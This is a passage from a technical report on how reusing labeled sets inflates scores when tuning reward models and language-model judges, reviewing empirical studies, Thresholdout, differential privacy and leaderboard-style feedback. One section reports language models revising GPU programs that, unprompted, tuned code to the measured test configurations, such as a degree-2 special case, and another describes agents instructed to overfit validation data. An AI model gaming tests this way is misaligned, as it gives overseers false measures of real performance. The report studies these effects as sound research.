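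They call the inflation small because, for 35 of the 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, the average gap between test-tuned and validation-tuned scores was below the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs. The inflation therefore matters little to someone reading a single published score, which could easily be a point off anyway. But averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise without removing the inflation, and test-tuning had a statistically significant advantage in all 40 combinations.

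Only two pairs of neighbors in the rankings swapped places, one pair 0.30 points apart on MRPC and the other 0.14 points apart on CoLA. But every design received the same thirty trials on the same data, so the inflation raised all the scores by similar amounts. A team that compares a heavily tuned new model with a current one that it tuned on other data, or hardly tuned at all, inflates only the new model's score. The gains that decide a late round of reward training can also be about as small as the score differences within the two pairs that swapped.

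RTE is the benchmark most like a set of preference pairs. It has two labels and about 500 test cases, and the validation-tuned models got between 59% and 74% of them right, a range that includes the accuracy of the Llama 2 reward models. Its average gap of 1.8 points would shrink to about 1.3 on 1,000 cases if the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. But the experiment covers only the milder kind of reuse, because random search chooses configurations without using earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

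### How often tuning selects a worse model

An inflated score doesn't harm selection if the best candidate still wins. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore compared the configurations that had led on validation data at some point in a search, and checked whether the final leader did worse on test data than an earlier one. They call this loss in test performance overtuning, and divide it by the largest test improvement that any leader had achieved over the first configuration.

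Suppose a team's first judge prompt agrees with people on 66% of new cases. A second prompt scores higher on the reused set and agrees with people on 68% of new cases. A third scores higher still on the reused set but agrees on only 67.5% of new cases. The overtuning is half a point, and the relative overtuning is 0.25, because half a point is a quarter of the two points gained. If the third prompt had agreed on 65.5%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the team would have done better to keep its first prompt.

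Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed search records from seven earlier studies. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was less than a tenth of the available gain. In about 10%, tuning produced a configuration worse than the one it started with. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it appeared in more than half the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

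These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Excluding them is reasonable because the measure divides by the improvement and becomes unstable when the improvement is near zero. But a reward-training project that has already made its easy gains may well see improvements this small, so the 10% figure could be too low or too high for late rounds.

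Evidence on whether adaptive search increases overfitting is mixed. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of 17 datasets in which gaps between validation and test scores were common on datasets of 1,000 cases or fewer, but did not grow with the number of search steps. In a later study of 64 datasets, the gap did grow with the number of steps when the search used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new configuration based on earlier scores. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from selecting the highest-scoring configuration, but inflation caused by adaptation could persist. Both studies involved tuning conventional machine learning models, not judges or reward models.

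### An agent that tunes a reward model

The experiment closest to reward training is in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). The researchers gave a training script and a task to an agent, a Claude Opus model that can write and run code. In each of up to several hundred rounds, the agent edited the script, trained a model, requested its score on a validation set and used the score to decide what to try next. It never saw the validation cases. Afterwards, the researchers scored the agent's models on a holdout set of the same size, drawn from the same data.

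One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The agent had 160,000 training pairs and 5,000 validation pairs, and another 5,000 pairs served as the holdout. The reward model was built on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Its score was log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gives to the answer people preferred, so a lower score is better.

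Validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight tasks, including this one. This is the best direct evidence that a reward model can be tuned repeatedly against the same set without overfitting, because an automated program was reacting to exact scores and could easily have overfit. However, the set was five times the size of the 1,000-pair set in this report's running example, so chance moved its scores less than half as much. The reward-model search also produced only four successive improvements.

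Bertran and colleagues wanted to test one explanation for such results: good machine learning strategies are short. A successful strategy may specify a type of model, an optimizer, a learning rate and a few other choices. A strategy that short can encode little about the quirks of individual validation cases, however many scores the agent has seen.

They tested this by having a second agent compress each improved strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only that prompt and the training data, and had to rebuild the model. The rebuilt model matched the original, or came within 5% of its validation score, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Agents given an empty prompt did only about as well as the original agent's first model, so the short prompts conveyed useful information.

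All four reward-model checkpoints passed, but the 5% rule is very loose for this task. The agent's first reward model had a log-loss of 0.672 on the holdout, and 5% above that is 0.706. A model that gives every pair a probability of one half has a log-loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so a reward model that had learned nothing would have passed at the first checkpoint. The test was stricter at later checkpoints, but the agreement between validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence than the four passes.

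The mathematics of short descriptions doesn't provide much of a guarantee here either. If a message has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of possible messages is limited, and the bound in the paper keeps the error below

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ, for any score between 0 and 1. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 cases, the bound at 95% confidence is about 20 points. With 1,000 cases it is 44 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the actual prompts use a small stock of familiar terms. They also found that agents did about as well when told only whether each model beat the best so far, an experiment that belongs with the later discussion of restricted feedback.

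Finally, they tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation cases and labels and telling them to maximize the validation score no matter what. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, though the reward-modeling set kept its 5,000 pairs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. When fresh agents tried to rebuild these models from prompts of up to 128 tokens, the advantage disappeared. Flagging every checkpoint whose validation score could not be reproduced this way caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

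The agents got these gaps by training on the validation data. In the reward model's case, they fine-tuned it on the validation pairs. This is ordinary leakage of test data into training, so the 38 cases provide little evidence about how fast overfitting happens when developers see only scores. They do show the risk of giving developers access to the validation data itself. A developer who copies difficult pairs and their labels into a judge's prompt as worked examples, then scores the judge on the same pairs, is doing much the same thing.

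### A judge prompt tuned on 540 labels

A judge prompt is easier to revise than a reward model, and reading individual errors is a normal way to revise it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) revised one this way in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, which studied whether language models turn facts into sentences accurately. They rated 540 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and repeatedly revised the prompt to match those labels, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. After freezing the prompt, they labeled another 108 outputs and scored five judges on both samples.

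They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning labels | Kappa, 108 new labels | Exact agreement, 540 | Exact agreement, 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
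| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa fell by 0.205 on the 108 new cases, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. The results fit that explanation, because DeepSeek was the only judge they used while revising the prompt, and its kappa fell far more than any other judge's. If the new cases had simply been harder, the other judges' kappas should have fallen sharply too. Random variation between runs is also too small to explain the fall. Running DeepSeek twice on the 540 cases with the same prompt changed its kappa by only 0.024.

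But with only 108 cases, chance could easily account for the 6.7-point drop in DeepSeek's exact agreement, since the standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points. Kappa fell more sharply, but a few large disagreements can change it a lot in a sample this size. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning labels, and it may have been unstable for reasons unrelated to tuning. Scoring the original prompt on both samples would help separate these explanations. If DeepSeek's kappa also fell with that prompt, the revisions would not be the cause.

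Kochelka and colleagues then used the new labels to help choose the judge. They picked Kimi K3 because its agreement was stable and it cost much less than Claude Opus 5. Its 0.711 is therefore no longer a fully held-out estimate, although choosing among five judges partly on cost probably inflated it very little. The researchers also assigned each case's single final label themselves, with no independent second opinion.

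DeepSeek's faithfulness scores were 0.177 points lower for sentences based on facts altered to be false than for sentences based on true facts, while Kimi's were 0.049 points lower. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the researchers would have reported a much larger effect of false facts on the models they were evaluating. Nobody trained a policy on either judge's scores, but a policy trained on such a judge's scores could learn from the same bias.

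### Automated search that fits the test conditions

The agents in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment showed little sign of overfitting when they received only a score. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, got a different result with more detailed feedback and a test that covered very few conditions. Gallego had three language models revise GPU programs to make them faster. In each round, a model proposed a new version and received detailed results for a handful of configurations, such as problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one if its overall score was better. Gallego then timed the final program on a configuration the search had not measured.

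Of 53 programs that showed clear gains on the measured configurations, 16 had no comparable gain on the new one. No prompt had told the models to game the test. In nine of these cases, the models had tuned the program for the measured configurations at the expense of others, and in two more, the program gave wrong results on other configurations. Three programs used strategies that happened to suit the measured data. The last two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement on the new configuration. In one of the worst cases, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that every measured problem had degree 2 and wrote a special code path for that degree. The program became eight times faster on those problems but 10% slower than the original on a problem of degree 3.

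Gallego deliberately chose new configurations that differed from the old ones, so this isn't strictly an optimism gap. The result shows how a search program can exploit a feature that identifies the test. A program that rewrites a judge's rubric after reading the judge's errors could do something similar. For example, it could add a clause about tax questions that fixes three pairs but makes the judge worse on other tax questions. That this happens often in judge development is a conjecture. Gallego tested only graphics programs on one type of chip, with one search of 10 to 15 rounds for each combination of task and model.

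### Whether the reasons for mild overfitting apply to reward training

Overfitting has been mild partly because models trained for the same task make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) showed, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times, but left open whether the effect applies outside image classification. In reward training, the effect very likely applies to neighboring checkpoints from one run. It is less certain for two judges built on different language models, or for a judge compared with a reward model, though a team can check by counting disagreements as in the previous section.

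When candidates are similar, reuse inflates scores less, but one candidate also can't be much better than another. Two judges that give different verdicts on 40 of 1,000 pairs can differ in score by at most 4 points. If they are equally good, the difference between their scores still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The similarity of two rubric versions is therefore no reason to trust a 0.6-point gain from a small edit.

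Choices such as learning rate, stopping time or data mixture plausibly cause little overfitting because they can be described briefly. Bertran and colleagues have shown that such recipes compress well on eight tasks, including reward modeling. The same may not hold for rubrics, because a page of grading rules has hundreds of tokens and someone may have added each rule in response to particular errors. The claim that good rubrics are compressible is a guess until someone tests it. A developer could use the same test, summarizing the rubric in 32 tokens, asking a fresh model to write a new one from the summary, and measuring how much of the gain in agreement remains.

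Large gains also protected the old benchmarks, but gains in reward training are often small. ImageNet accuracy, with five guesses allowed per image, rose by about 17 points between AlexNet, an influential early network, and the best models of 2019. The test set is so large that chance could explain only a tiny part of that rise. An early round of reward training may also gain several points, but decisions in later rounds often depend on differences of less than one point, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 1,000 pairs.

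High accuracy also helps, because the scores of more accurate models vary less by chance. On 1,000 cases, a classifier with 94% accuracy, typical of the CIFAR-10 models in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, has a standard error of 0.75 points. A reward model with 65% accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. Reward models are unlikely to reach 94% on ordinary sets, because people disagree about many preference pairs.

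Having only two labels makes deliberate overfitting easier, as the previous section explained, but in ordinary development it seems to matter less than the size of the set. Bertran and colleagues' agents also tuned models on two tasks with two labels each, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000 and whether a film review was positive. Neither task showed a noticeable gap, but their validation sets were large, with 50,000 and 20,000 cases.

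Noisy labels probably worsen overfitting on a small set. If a labeler picked the worse answer by mistake, a developer who rewrites the rubric to match that label is fitting noise. Noisy preferences did not lead to visible overfitting in the HH-RLHF experiment, but that experiment used 5,000 pairs and an agent that saw only scores. It did not test a developer who reads the errors on a set of 1,000.

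No experiment described here combines all the difficult conditions and has enough fresh labels to measure the result. RTE had few cases and two labels, but the search did not use earlier scores. The HH-RLHF agent responded to its scores, but on a larger set. Kochelka and colleagues revised their prompt using a small set of labels, but had only 108 new labels to check it. A team that keeps the best of thirty similar candidates on 1,000 pairs can reasonably expect an optimism gap of 1 to 1.5 points. It is unknown how much several rounds of revision would add to that gap.

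## Answering queries with added noise: the reusable holdout

A team can reuse the same labels more safely if a program controls access to them and gives out less than the exact score. The best-known program of this kind is Thresholdout, the "reusable holdout" that Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. It confirms a development score that is close to the holdout score, returns a noisy correction otherwise, and stops after a fixed number of corrections. Its mathematical guarantee holds however the team uses the answers, even in a deliberate attack such as the majority vote. But on 2,000 pairs the guarantee is far too weak to be useful, and Thresholdout often can't show which of two judges is better when they are two points apart.

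### How Thresholdout works

The team needs two sets of labels from the same source, a development set and a protected set. It can use the development set however it likes, but only the program can read the protected set. When the team submits a candidate, the program scores it on both.

If the two scores are close, the program returns the development score, which the team could have calculated itself, so the team learns only that the protected score is similar. If the scores are far apart, the candidate has probably overfitted the development labels, and the program returns the protected score plus random noise. The program stops answering after it has returned a set number of these noisy scores.

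The program takes a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B as parameters. In the pseudocode below, Lap(b) is a new random draw from a Laplace distribution that is symmetric around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4b.

```
t ← T + Lap(2σ)
for each candidate f:
    if B < 1:
        return no answer
    gap ← |protected score of f − development score of f|
    if gap > t + Lap(4σ):
        B ← B − 1
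        t ← T + Lap(2σ)
        return protected score of f + Lap(σ)
    else:
        return development score of f
```

The reusable holdout must add noise to the comparison as well as to the answer. With a fixed threshold, a developer could submit slightly different candidates and infer the protected score from the point at which the confirmations stop. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which corrects the development score only when it is too high.

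### Differential privacy

Thresholdout is based on differential privacy, a standard that lets researchers publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Informally, a program meets the standard if replacing any single record (here, one labeled pair) would barely change the probability of any output.

The exact definition has two parameters, ε and δ. A randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all sets S and S′ that differ in one record and for every collection O of possible outputs,

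Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one pair can raise the probability of an output by at most 10.5%. A positive δ allows rare exceptions, but the calculations below use δ = 0, known as pure differential privacy.

An exact score never meets the pure standard. On 2,000 pairs, changing one label can move a score from 68.00% to 68.05%, so an output that was certain becomes impossible. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5 points solves this, because the 0.05-point shift then changes the likelihood of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1. Always answering 50% would be perfectly private but useless, so the choice of σ must balance privacy against accuracy.

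Privacy losses add up over a series of queries, even when later queries depend on earlier answers. For a protected set of n pairs, Thresholdout's total loss is at most

ε = 2B / (σn).

Half of this comes from the noisy comparisons and half from the corrections. Confirmations add nothing to the total. Replacing one pair moves every gap by at most 1/n, and moving the threshold by the same amount would leave all the confirmations unchanged. Because the threshold is random, a slightly different one is almost as likely, so even a long run of confirmations reveals little about any one pair.

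Further processing of the output also preserves differential privacy. If the team learns about the protected labels only through Thresholdout, every candidate it builds from the answers is as private as the answers, whether the designer is a person, an agent or a search program.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

To overfit the protected set, a developer must learn chance features of that sample. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about them.

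Before the first query, each protected pair is a random draw from the source. The answers barely depend on any one pair, so seeing all the answers changes the probability that this draw produced any particular pair by a factor of at most e^ε. Given everything the team knows, a candidate's expected score on the protected set is therefore within e^ε − 1 of its true accuracy. If ε is 0.05, the two differ by at most about five percentage points, whichever candidate the team chooses.

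The proof must also show that the program's answers are close to this expected score. Jung and colleagues imagine redrawing the protected set after the last answer, choosing each possible set according to its probability conditional on those answers. The redrawn set has the same statistical relationship to the answers as the real one, so if the answers are reliably close to scores on the real set, they are also reliably close to scores on the redrawn set. They are therefore close to the average score over all possible redraws, which is the expected score.

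The majority-vote attack needs to learn whether each random labeling did slightly better or worse than chance on the protected labels. It fails against Thresholdout because a random labeling scores about 50% on both sets, so the program usually just confirms the development score, which doesn't reveal this information.

### The guarantee and the size of the set

Suppose a team plans m queries and wants every answer to be within τ of the candidate's true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − β. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). The guarantee then holds until B candidates have had development scores more than τ/2 away from their true accuracy. Substituting the paper's constants gives the required number of protected pairs:

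n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ².

The number of queries has little effect on the required set size because it appears only inside a logarithm. At 95% confidence, going from 50 queries to 5,000 increases the required size by 56%. Doubling the correction budget doubles the size, and halving the tolerated error quadruples it. The constants in the formula are so large that a team would need 318 million protected pairs for 50 queries, ten corrections and an error of two points.

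A second bound grows with √B instead of B, which is why *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) can describe the permitted number of uses as growing roughly with the square of the holdout's size. With the original constants, however, this bound is better than the first only for budgets above about 20,000, far more corrections than a team with 2,000 pairs could use.

Thresholdout developed from a method that answers every query from the same sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began this line of work in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Their practical method adds noise to every answer and can answer roughly n² adaptive questions from a sample of size n. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the bounds with an optimal analysis of how the stability provided by noise protects against overfitting. Thresholdout needs far fewer labels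 than the earlier method when most development scores are accurate, because confirming a score doesn't use up the budget.

### The original experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 variables. In the first test, every variable was random noise and each label was a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases.

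A simulated analyst looked for variables whose correlation with the label had the same direction on the training and holdout sets and was above a minimum size on both. From these, the analyst kept up to 500 with the largest training correlations and combined them in a simple vote. With an ordinary holdout, the 500-variable classifier scored over 63% on both sets but no better than chance on new data. These are averages over 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a point.

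The researchers then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout with a four-point threshold. The classifier's actual score on the holdout set showed essentially no overfitting. Thresholdout's reported score could still be up to about four points too high, because the program returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is below the threshold.

In the second test, 20 of the 10,000 variables were weakly related to the label. A vote of exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide the real pattern.

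These tests demonstrate the method well, but the conditions were favorable. The parameters were smaller than the proof requires, and the program used normal noise instead of Laplace noise. The holdout set was also large enough that the four-point threshold equaled eight standard errors. With 2,000 coin-flip labels, eight standard errors would be about nine points, and a threshold that large would hide nearly all the differences that matter in choosing a judge.

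### Four judges and 2,000 protected pairs

Suppose a team has 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 protected pairs, and its judges match the human labels on about 68% of pairs. Even without overfitting, a judge's scores on the two sets will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The team sets the threshold at 3 points, the noise scale at 0.5 points and the budget at two corrections. The scores and random draws below are invented.

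| Judge | Development score | Protected score (hidden) | Noisy threshold (hidden) | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.0% | 66.2% | 2.5 points | 67.0% | 2 |
| B | 69.0% | 68.2% | 4.9 | 69.0% | 2 |
| C | 74.0% | 67.5% | 4.1 | 66.9% | 1 |
| D | 70.0% | 68.9% | 0.4 | 69.4% | 0 |

Thresholdout works best on Judge C. Someone had rewritten the judge's rubric to fix errors on the development pairs, and Thresholdout detected the resulting 6.5-point gap between the development and protected scores. The corrected score is 0.6 points below the true protected score, but the team can see that most of the gain was not real.

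A serious weakness of this method is that confirming the scores of judges A and B doesn't establish which judge is better. B leads by two points on both sets, but the team learns only that neither development score is far from its protected score. If B's protected score had been 66.0%, slightly below A's, the gap between B's two scores would still have been under the noisy threshold, and the program would have returned the same 69.0%.

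Judge D triggered the team's last correction by chance, because its gap was only 1.1 points but the threshold had randomly fallen to 0.4. A fifth query would therefore get no answer. With these settings, a judge that has overfitted neither set has about a 25% chance of triggering a correction, or about 17% with the one-sided version.

Two corrected scores can be compared with each other, but the added noise gives their difference a standard deviation of one point, half the two-point difference the team wants to detect. If two judges give different verdicts on 10% of the pairs, sampling error has a standard deviation of another 0.7 points. The combined standard deviation is about 1.2 points, the same precision as exact scores on only 670 pairs.

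### What the guarantee says about 2,000 pairs

With these settings, the total privacy loss is ε = 0.4. Dwork and colleagues show that the probability that a candidate's protected score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n). In this example, the bound rules out errors above 40 points. To rule out errors above five points, the team would have to raise the noise scale to 4 points. The random part of the threshold would then have a standard deviation of 25 points, which would make the comparison almost meaningless.

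A full guarantee must also account for the gap between the answer and the protected score. For each method, the table below gives a 95% confidence bound on the largest error among the four answers. The first row uses the values of T and σ that the theorem requires, and the next three use the values from the example.

| Method | Maximum error guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, main theorem | 298 points |
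| Dwork and colleagues, privacy bound with the example's settings | 51 |
| Rogers and colleagues, bound for Thresholdout | 78 |
| Jung and colleagues, general theorem | 70 |
| A new set of 500 pairs for each query | 7 |

Accuracy can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so the main theorem guarantees nothing here. The third row uses bounds that Rogers, Srebro and colleagues recalculated with better constants in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). For a single query with T set to zero, their formula gives a bound of about 45 points with the best choice of noise. They found no useful guarantee for Thresholdout alone at any of the sizes they tested.

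The newer bounds can be looser than the older privacy bound because their improvements apply under other conditions. Rogers and colleagues' bound loosens at high confidence levels. Jung and colleagues demonstrate their improvement on a method that adds normally distributed noise to every answer. Their guarantee for that method beats splitting the data at much smaller dataset sizes than earlier proofs allowed. With four queries and 2,000 pairs, splitting is still far better than any of the guarantees for Thresholdout, but whether a team should split or reuse its labels also depends on how many queries it needs.

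Thresholdout probably does much better in practice than it is guaranteed to. In one of Rogers and colleagues' simulations, a program submitted up to 40,000 queries, some designed to exploit earlier answers. Thresholdout answered every query to within ten points when it had more than 5,000 cases. But the researchers tuned its parameters for this sequence of queries, and ten points is five times the difference between judges A and B. Neither their simulations nor the original experiment included a reward model or a language-model judge.

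Rogers and colleagues also propose a way to benefit from this good behavior without relying on worst-case theory. Their method, Guess and Check, divides the data into a guess set and a holdout set. Any method, including Thresholdout, can use the guess set to propose an answer and a margin of error, such as 68% plus or minus 10 points. The program checks the proposal against the holdout set and releases it if it passes. Otherwise, the program returns a rounded holdout score and requires more evidence for later proposals. In their simulations, the method beat splitting with about 2,000 or more cases. It is therefore a better choice than Thresholdout alone for a team that needs a formal guarantee, but the main comparisons also allowed errors of ten points.

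### How the protection can fail

Thresholdout loses most of its value if training has inflated the development scores. Suppose a reward model scores 80% on pairs it was trained on and 66% on new ones. A 14-point gap will nearly always trigger a correction, so a budget of ten corrections lasts about ten queries, however good the reward models are. The simplest remedy is to keep the development pairs out of training. Dwork and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds for any other way of guessing the score. If earlier versions lost 14 points on new pairs, the team can subtract 14 from the development score and have the program check that estimate.

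Related pairs make scores less precise and also weaken the privacy guarantee, which covers one record at a time. If the 2,000 pairs come from 400 prompts with five pairs each, replacing a prompt can change five records, so the effective ε is five times as large. Protecting whole prompts at the original ε would require a noise scale of 2.5 points instead of 0.5.

If ten people each labeled 200 pairs, hiding one person's influence would require 200 times as much noise as hiding one pair's, or a scale of 100 points. A team that wants to know how well its judge would agree with other labelers needs more labelers, because noise can't make ten people represent a larger population.

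The most likely failure is that the team learns about the protected labels outside Thresholdout, which the guarantee doesn't cover. This happens if an engineer reads fifty of the judge's errors on the protected pairs before editing the rubric, or if another team calculates exact scores on the same set and shares them. An evaluation log that records the hidden gap or the random seed behind the noise has a similar effect. The team can prevent much of this by storing the protected labels where only the scoring program can read them and by inspecting individual errors only on development pairs.

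## Reporting only improvements: leaderboards and one-bit feedback

Teams usually want to know which of two judges is better, and Thresholdout often can't show this. A program can answer more directly by comparing each candidate with the best one so far and reporting only improvements. In the strictest version, it answers only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 pairs, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, this guarantees that the winner's score is accurate to within about five points. Automated agents that got only these answers did as well as agents that saw exact scores. The guarantee weakens when a team tracks helpfulness, safety and other criteria separately, because more candidates then count as improvements.

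### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The Ladder stores the best score it has reported. If a candidate beats that score by more than a set margin η, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and reports it. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

```
best ← 0
for each candidate f:
    if score of f > best + η:
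        best ← score of f, rounded to a multiple of η
    return best
```

Suppose a team submits six versions of a judge to a Ladder with 1,000 pairs and a margin of two points. The scores below are invented.

| Judge version | Score on the pairs (hidden) | Score needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | Above 2% | 66% |
| 2 | 67.5% | Above 68% | 66% |
| 3 | 68.7% | Above 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 69.9% | Above 70% | 68% |
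| 5 | 67.1% | Above 70% | 68% |
| 6 | 71.2% | Above 70% | 72% |

Versions 4 and 5 get the same answer, although version 4 scored 1.2 points above version 3 and version 5 scored 1.6 points below it. The team therefore keeps version 3, and may have rejected either a better judge or one that scored higher only by luck. If versions 3 and 4 are equally good and give different verdicts on 100 pairs, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of one point, so a lead of 1.2 points is weak evidence that version 4 is better.

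Rounding makes some steps easier than others. Version 4 needed to beat version 3's true sample score by only 1.3 points, but a seventh version would have to beat version 6's by 2.8.

A fixed margin is hard to choose before a project starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes the margin from the scores. A candidate must beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the candidate and the record holder disagree on D preference pairs, the candidate must be right on about √D more of them than the record holder. With 84 disagreements, √D is 9.2, so a candidate that wins 47 and loses 37 just passes. The test is lenient, since a candidate exactly as good as the record holder would pass about 16% of the time even on new pairs. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or adaptive reuse.

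Even so, this version withstood the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels. The final submission's score was no further from its true value than the best of the same number of random labelings would be. The attack fails because a random labeling seldom beats the best earlier score, which leaves the attacker very few labelings to combine. When a program scores 1,000 of them in turn, only about seven are expected to beat all earlier ones, and requiring a margin lowers that number.

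Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality that used 3,600 cases to compute public scores. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly. The changes were probably noise, because after a Bonferroni correction the leading submission differed significantly from only two of the other nine. The replay shows that the Ladder can rank finished submissions about as well as exact scores can, but not whether contestants would have built equally good models with less feedback.

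### Why tracking the best takes fewer labels

The impossibility results of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman apply to programs that must answer every query accurately. The Ladder avoids them because, at any point, it only has to closely estimate the true accuracy of the best candidate so far. It gives no estimate for a candidate that doesn't set a record. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, argues that this is enough for benchmarks, hyperparameter tuning, and even deciding when to stop training.

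The proof works by counting the candidates the team could have submitted. If the team learns about the labels only from the program, the answers so far determine its next candidate, apart from influences unrelated to the labels. Fewer possible histories of answers mean fewer possible candidates. The team could in principle have listed all of these candidates before seeing the labels, so the error bound for a fixed list applies, with k as the number of possible candidates.

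With exact scores on 5,000 pairs, 49 answers can form about 10¹⁸¹ different histories. The Ladder's answers can only rise, and with a two-point margin they can rise at most fifty times, however many queries the team makes. A history is then fully described by when the answer rose and to what value, which leaves about 10²⁹ possible candidates over 50 queries.

That number is still enormous, but the bound depends on its logarithm. At 95% confidence, the reported score is within about 10 points of the best candidate's true accuracy after 50 queries, and within 19 points after 5,000. No such guarantee is possible with exact scores, because on 5,000 coin-flip labels the majority vote would reach 79% after 5,000 queries, 29 points too high. On 1,000 pairs, the Ladder's bound for 50 queries is 21 points, too loose to be very useful.

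With the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's bound on the error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k queries and n labels. Hardt later showed that adding noise improves the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). This still falls short of the n^(−1/2) limit for a fixed list, so some of the gap may come from the proofs. He also showed that any further improvement to his bound would improve the known bounds for answering every query, where progress has been slow.

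All of this assumes that everyone who uses the labels shares one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a contestant with M accounts, each with its own Ladder, and finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Similarly, four engineers who each keep a private record on the same 1,000 pairs and share what they learn would need roughly four times as many labels for the same guarantee, so a team should keep a single record.

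Some teams already do something much like the Ladder by hand when they look at the holdout score only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best. Blum and Hardt suggest this is one reason reuse has sometimes done little harm. But it works only if developers ignore the scores of losing candidates, which is difficult when they can see them.

### Reducing the answer to one bit

Bertran and colleagues removed the score from the feedback. Their program compares each candidate with the best so far and returns "improved" if it scores higher by any amount, or "not improved" otherwise. It stops after a set number of queries, T, or improvements, K, whichever comes first.

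The short answers make the histories easy to count. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. To identify the candidate that makes the jth improvement, one only has to know which of the other T − 1 queries produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possibilities is therefore at most

N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

For the second improvement in 50 queries, that is 49. For the seventh, it is about 14 million.

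Each possibility corresponds to a candidate that doesn't depend on the particular labels in the set. The error bound for a fixed list therefore applies with N_j candidates, and setting 2N_j exp(−2ε²n) equal to a tolerated error rate δ_j gives

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n).

Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% error rate equally among the K intervals so that all of them hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. When K is seven, δ_j is 0.05/7. The table shows the resulting half-widths for 50 queries.

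| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width, 5,000 pairs | Half-width, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 10.5 |

For small numbers of queries, this guarantee is much better than Thresholdout's. With 2,000 protected pairs and four judges, as in the previous section, the half-width is at most 3.9 points, compared with 7 points when the pairs are split into four separate sets. The one-bit program also reports whether judge B scored higher than judge A on the protected pairs, which Thresholdout couldn't do. But the team gets no guarantee for a judge that doesn't set a record, and it doesn't see any scores until the search is over.

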